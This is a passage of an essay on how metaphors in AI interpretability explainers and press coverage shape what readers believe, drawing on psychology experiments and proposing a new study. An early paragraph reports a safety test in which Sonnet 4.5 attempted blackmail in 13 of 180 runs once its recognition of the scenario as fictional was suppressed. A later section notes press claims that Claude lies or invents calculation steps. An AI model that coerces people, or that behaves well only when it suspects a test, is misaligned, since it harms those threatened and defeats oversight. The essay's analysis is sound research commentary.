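Nanda explains why one might expect this without any theory of consciousness. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves basketball, Chicago and other facts before it has computed which of them it will need. Many later computations might use "basketball", so representing it the same way each time is efficient, much as a programmer gives a variable one name throughout a program. Since the model may eventually have to output "basketball", it also helps if that representation is close to the one for outputting the word. Nanda calls the result "working memory", which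 suggests temporary storage but not a central broadcaster.

The lens's practical uses don't depend on the name either. In a scenario designed to tempt Sonnet 4.5 into blackmail, the readout contained "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but did so in 13 after the researchers removed directions for such words. Nanda accepts that the effect is probably real but sees a problem with measuring it this way, because removing the direction for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake" in its reasoning. That alone could change what it does next.

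The theory itself contributed ideas for experiments. Dehaene and Naccache proposed one based on conditioning, in which a person or animal learns that one event predicts another. According to their theory, this learning requires conscious access only when there is a gap between the events. Lindsey suggested a version for Claude in which the first word of a list predicts the last. For example, a list that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, removing the J-space made Claude worse at predicting the last word when other words came between the two, but not when they were adjacent.

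## What such metaphors do to readers' beliefs

Critics assume that the laboratories' metaphors mislead readers, while defenders assume that the metaphors help readers understand. Experiments can test both claims, because both are about what people come to believe. News coverage shows which of a laboratory's words and caveats journalists repeat, but it can't settle which side is right.

### From the explainer to the headline

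In May 2024 Anthropic published an explainer titled *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, which claimed only a rough map. Axios's headline, *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024), changed "mind" to "brain" and left out that the map was rough. The article itself was more careful, saying that the researchers had mapped "portions" of the model's "mind" and including the main caveat, that the features found were a fraction of an unknown total. Press coverage went further beyond Anthropic's claims about future uses than about the finding itself. Anthropic had written that similar techniques might one day help to monitor AI systems, whereas GZERO Media's *Looking inside the black box* hoped that companies would "soon have much more control over their creations".

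Waters (2025) repeated the "AI microscope" metaphor of March 2025 in a headline, *Anthropic Develops AI 'Microscope' to Reveal the Hidden Mechanics of LLM Thought*. In Fortune, Kahn (2025) compared the tool to the fMRI scans that neuroscientists use (*Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*). In TIME, Perrigo used both the microscope and fMRI comparisons and added that the researchers could see "in perfect HD" which features and circuits were active (*How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*). Anthropic had not claimed this. Researchers can read a model's activations exactly, but the features and circuits come from an imperfect copy of the model, whose errors are not caused by low resolution.

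Reporters also made Claude sound more deliberate. The full headline of VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* adds that AI "secretly plans ahead and sometimes lies", and Kahn wrote that Claude can lie to please a user. Anthropic had used neither "secretly" nor "lies". It had described one of Claude's maths answers as "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speaking without caring whether what one says is true, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth. Kahn also applied a quotation about invented calculations to easy questions. In its explainer, Anthropic had used those words about a hard question, the cosine of a large number. In the easy example, the square root of 0.64, Claude's stated steps were genuine.

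The three longer articles kept some limits of the method and lost others.

| Limit of the method | Anthropic's explainer | Perrigo | Kahn | VentureBeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captures only part of the computation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| May show artefacts of the tools | Yes | No | Only as "an approximation" | No |
| Takes hours of work for a short prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, without a figure |
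| Relies on a separately trained model | No | No | Yes | No |
| Gives insight on about a quarter of prompts | No | No | No | No |

Most of the caveats in Anthropic's explainer appeared in the three articles, though all the writers left them until near the end. Kahn restored one of the two caveats that Anthropic had left out, and nobody restored the other. Three articles are a very small sample, but they suggest that a laboratory has considerable control over which limits the public hears about.

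People add further errors when they retell these accounts. TechSpot, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, wrote that researchers had traced concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge to particular "regions" inside a model. People talk about brains in terms of regions, but a feature in a model is a pattern across many neurons.

The global workspace paper led to a wider range of headlines in July 2026. Tahir (2026), in *Anthropic study reveals the hidden 'mind' of Claude AI*, and Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'*, put the mental words in quotation marks. Tom's Guide said that Claude had created "its own brain space", but the first half of its headline, *'We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us'*, came from Anthropic's own video. Liu Xiaojie (2026), at the Chinese business outlet Yicai, used the headline *Is AI Becoming Conscious?* Her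 opening says that Claude can carry out "conscious" reasoning, with the word in quotation marks, and she explained only towards the end that similar computation doesn't mean the model feels anything. Anthropic had given that caveat in the introduction and again near the end.

Other outlets gave the caveat more prominence than Anthropic had. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) has it in the second paragraph and adds that the research paper contains the word "conscious" more than 200 times. On the Israeli science site Hayadan, Roey Tzezana (2026) put it in the headline, which translates roughly as "Anthropic revealed an internal 'workspace' in Claude but did not prove that it is self-aware".

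*Anthropic research finds a structure in Claude resembling human consciousness* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese site Huxiu, complained instead that talk of an inner life had overshadowed the more important result of the blackmail test. But it overstated that result, saying that Claude simply made the threat once researchers had removed the signs that it recognised the test. Claude made the threat in only 13 of 180 runs after this change.

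This coverage shows what journalists passed on, but it isn't evidence of what readers came to believe, and some readers were skeptical. When Slashdot, a technology forum, carried the story as *A Silent Workspace In Claude Mirrors Key Features of Human Consciousness*, one commenter pointed out that a computer processor also has a region for arithmetic that takes no part in its automatic control. Others took the word "conscious" as salesmanship. People who post comments don't represent all readers, but their remarks suggest that a grand metaphor might lower trust in a result as well as raise it.

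### Brain talk and brain pictures

Since 2008, psychologists have been testing a closely related worry, that people find an explanation more convincing when it mentions the brain. In the original experiments, Deena Weisberg and her colleagues described a psychological finding and then gave a good or bad explanation of it, with or without a sentence of irrelevant neuroscience.

One of their findings was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it, an effect called the "curse of knowledge". The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. The bad one, that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, only restated the finding. The sentence added to each explanation cited brain scans to attribute the effect to "frontal lobe brain circuitry", but this explained nothing more.

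Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) summarise the results in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*. All three groups of participants preferred good explanations to bad ones. The irrelevant neuroscience sentence made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and to 22 students on a neuroscience course. It did not have this effect on 48 experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when the sentence was included. The review *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* adds that later work ruled out length and jargon as the cause.

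The finding that irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations more convincing has held up, but the effect is modest. A meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, covering 60 experiments and 13,800 participants, found a mild influence on laypeople. Väth and colleagues then ran an online study with 430 people, ranging from some without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Each person rated up to four explanations on a scale from −3 to +3. The irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. More troublingly, the gap between ratings of good and bad explanations was surprisingly small at every level of expertise. For readers who can barely tell an explanation from a restatement, that difficulty is a bigger problem than the choice of metaphor.

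The same team's classroom data show how much such results vary. Over fifteen years, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one version of the "curse of knowledge" explanation on a scale from −2 to +2.

| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Here the brain sentence hardly helped the bad explanation and considerably hurt the good one. These are averages for a single example, and they varied a great deal from one year's students to the next, so they don't overturn the meta-analysis, but they make it risky to predict how a particular audience will respond to a particular sentence.

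The evidence that pictures of brains persuade readers is weaker than the evidence that words about brains do. In 2008 David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that readers rated the scientific reasoning in articles about brain research more highly when the text came with a brain image than when it came with a bar graph or no image. The finding became famous, and *Empirical neuroenchantment* cites it as evidence of a fascination with brain science that leads people to overestimate what scientists know. But in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) repeated the study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, combined their data with the original, and concluded that a brain image has little or no influence.

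The team did replicate a persuasive effect of neuroscience in words, so their readers had not simply become harder to impress. BPS Research Digest's *Are we now blasé about brain scans?* (2013) suggests that the picture may have added nothing because the article's text already said so much about the brain. It also reports that the neuroscientist Martha Farah and her colleague Cayce Hook jokingly called the belief in persuasive brain images the "seductive allure of 'seductive allure'". Critics of AI metaphors should be wary of the same mistake, because the idea that the public falls for scans and microscopes is itself appealing, and people believed the claim about brain images for years on thin evidence.

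These experiments bear only indirectly on language models. They deliberately used irrelevant neuroscience, whereas "microscope" at least refers to a method that the AI researchers used. The effect may also not be specific to neuroscience. Väth and colleagues cite follow-up work in which people preferred explanations that mention smaller parts or more basic processes, across several sciences. If that preference explains the effect, then "features", "circuits" and "attention heads" could appeal to readers in the same way, and rewriting an explainer in computational language would not remove the appeal.

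### A beast, a virus or a problem

A metaphor might also change what readers infer. The best-known evidence is a study of crime, *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), in which Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave people a short report on rising crime in an invented city and asked what the city should do. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting it, with identical statistics. Of those who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, against 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest proposed looking for root causes or reforming schools and the economy. Only 3% named the metaphor as an influence on their answer, and most pointed to the statistics.

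In the later experiments, changing a single word in the first sentence, "beast" or "virus", was enough to change people's answers. When people instead supplied a synonym for one of those words and then read a report with neither metaphor, both groups gave the same answers, so thinking about the word did not produce the effect by itself. The metaphor also affected which topic people chose to investigate further when it was in the first sentence, but it had no reliable effect in the last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky take this to mean that people use an early metaphor to organise the facts that follow. If they are right, a metaphor in a headline matters more than the same metaphor further down, and a caveat in the closing paragraphs comes after readers have done much of their interpreting.

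In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers doubted that the metaphor affected readers' reasoning. They noted that the rest of the Addison text, with its "weakened" defences and a city that "succumbed", fits both an animal attack and an illness, and that nobody had tested a neutral version. They added one, "Crime is a problem", along with texts stripped of the supporting metaphors, and ran four experiments in the Netherlands and the United States. None showed an effect of the metaphor. The first three were too small to rule out a slight effect, so they made the last one four times as large.

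The table gives the share of people who preferred enforcement. The percentages for the last two rows come from the researchers' published counts.

| Experiment | Answers counted | Beast | Virus | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, several metaphors | 455 | 74% | 56% | – |
| One word, in the first sentence | 246 | 71% | 54% | – |
| Synonym task, no metaphor in the text | 220 | 64% | 65% | – |
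| One word first, choosing a topic to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% | – |
| One word last, choosing a topic to investigate | 172 | 31% | 36% | – |
| Steen and colleagues, largest experiment | 1,026 | 53% | 55% | 56% |

Steen and colleagues' study, in the last row, did not directly repeat the one in the first row but followed up a later paper from the same team, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, in which readers chose from a list of measures instead of writing their own. A list may remind people of options that the metaphor had pushed out of mind, though the earlier paper did find an effect with one. The original researchers then reported in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that they had replicated their results, and noted that public opinion can change between studies. The dispute leaves little support for the claim that one word reliably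 sways readers by 15 or 20 percentage points. A smaller effect, or one limited to certain texts and questions, remains possible.

Steen and colleagues did find that the text changed people's minds. In their first two experiments, they asked for opinions before and after reading, and scored them from 0 for two reform measures to 2 for two enforcement measures. In the first American experiment, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15, whichever version people read. Being told that crime was rising changed their opinions, whether or not the text called crime a beast. Similarly, an explainer that says researchers can follow a model's steps from one word to the next may lead readers to overestimate what the researchers know, even if it doesn't use the microscope metaphor.

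### Human-like descriptions of AI products

Nearly everyone already has opinions about crime, so findings about crime metaphors may not apply to AI. In 2024, Nanna Inie, Emily Bender and two colleagues asked 954 people which of two fictitious AI products they would trust more, after randomly assigning them to read either human-like or plain descriptions. Biological metaphor was one of the four kinds of human-like language they distinguished. Overall, the human-like wording did not make people more likely to trust a product, and the kind of product made more difference.

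This is evidence against the simplest version of the critics' case, that human-like words always raise trust. But trusting a product is different from believing that researchers understand it. Someone could read that a company has an MRI scanner for its model, conclude that the company knows exactly what the model is doing, and still not trust the model with their money.

### An experiment that would settle more

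None of the experiments above varied the wording of a finding about the inside of a language model. A direct test would be cheap. It needs one result, three wordings and questions whose answers the researchers already know. Claude's rhymes would serve well, because the published work gives figures for them. Each participant would read the same short account, with a different opening:

- *Microscope:* "Using a microscope for AI, researchers found that Claude plans its rhymes."
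- *Brain scan:* "Using a brain scan for AI, researchers found that Claude plans its rhymes."
- *Plain:* "Using software that analyses the numbers inside a model, researchers found that Claude plans its rhymes."

The verb has to stay the same. If one version had "plans" and another "stores a rhyming word in advance", nobody could tell whether the instrument or the verb had made the difference. (The verb deserves an experiment of its own.)

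The questions should cover certainty, coverage and agency. For certainty, readers would say how likely the finding is to be right, and whether the researchers watched the steps directly or worked them out from an approximate copy of the model and then tested them on the original. For coverage, they would estimate how many poems out of 100 the team found to have a planned rhyme (about 50) and how many prompts out of 100 the method gave insight into (about 25). For agency, they would say whether Claude wants its lines to rhyme and whether it could explain its choice of word. The options would include "the research did not test this", which is the correct answer to both agency questions.

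Known answers matter because a difference between groups doesn't show which group is wrong. If readers of the microscope version guess that the method works on 80 prompts in 100 and readers of the plain version guess 40, the metaphor has misled people about coverage. If all three groups guess 80, the error comes from the missing figure rather than the metaphor. If the microscope group guesses too high but does best on the question about the copy, the metaphor has informed readers about the copy while misleading them about coverage, a result that neither critics nor defenders seem to expect.

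The crime studies show how many readers this would take. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between two proportions p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a difference as large as the one in the first crime experiment (74% against 56%) takes about 110 readers per version, while detecting a difference of 55% against 50% takes about 1,600. Since the larger replications found much smaller effects than the early studies, the cautious choice is nearer to 1,600. The sample should include machine learning engineers as well as laypeople, because how much irrelevant neuroscience persuaded readers depended on their expertise.

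Half of each group could also read one extra sentence, directly after the opening, saying that the team found planned rhymes in only about half of the poems. If that sentence brought readers' estimates close to the truth whichever wording they had read, a laboratory could keep the microscope metaphor and add the figure.
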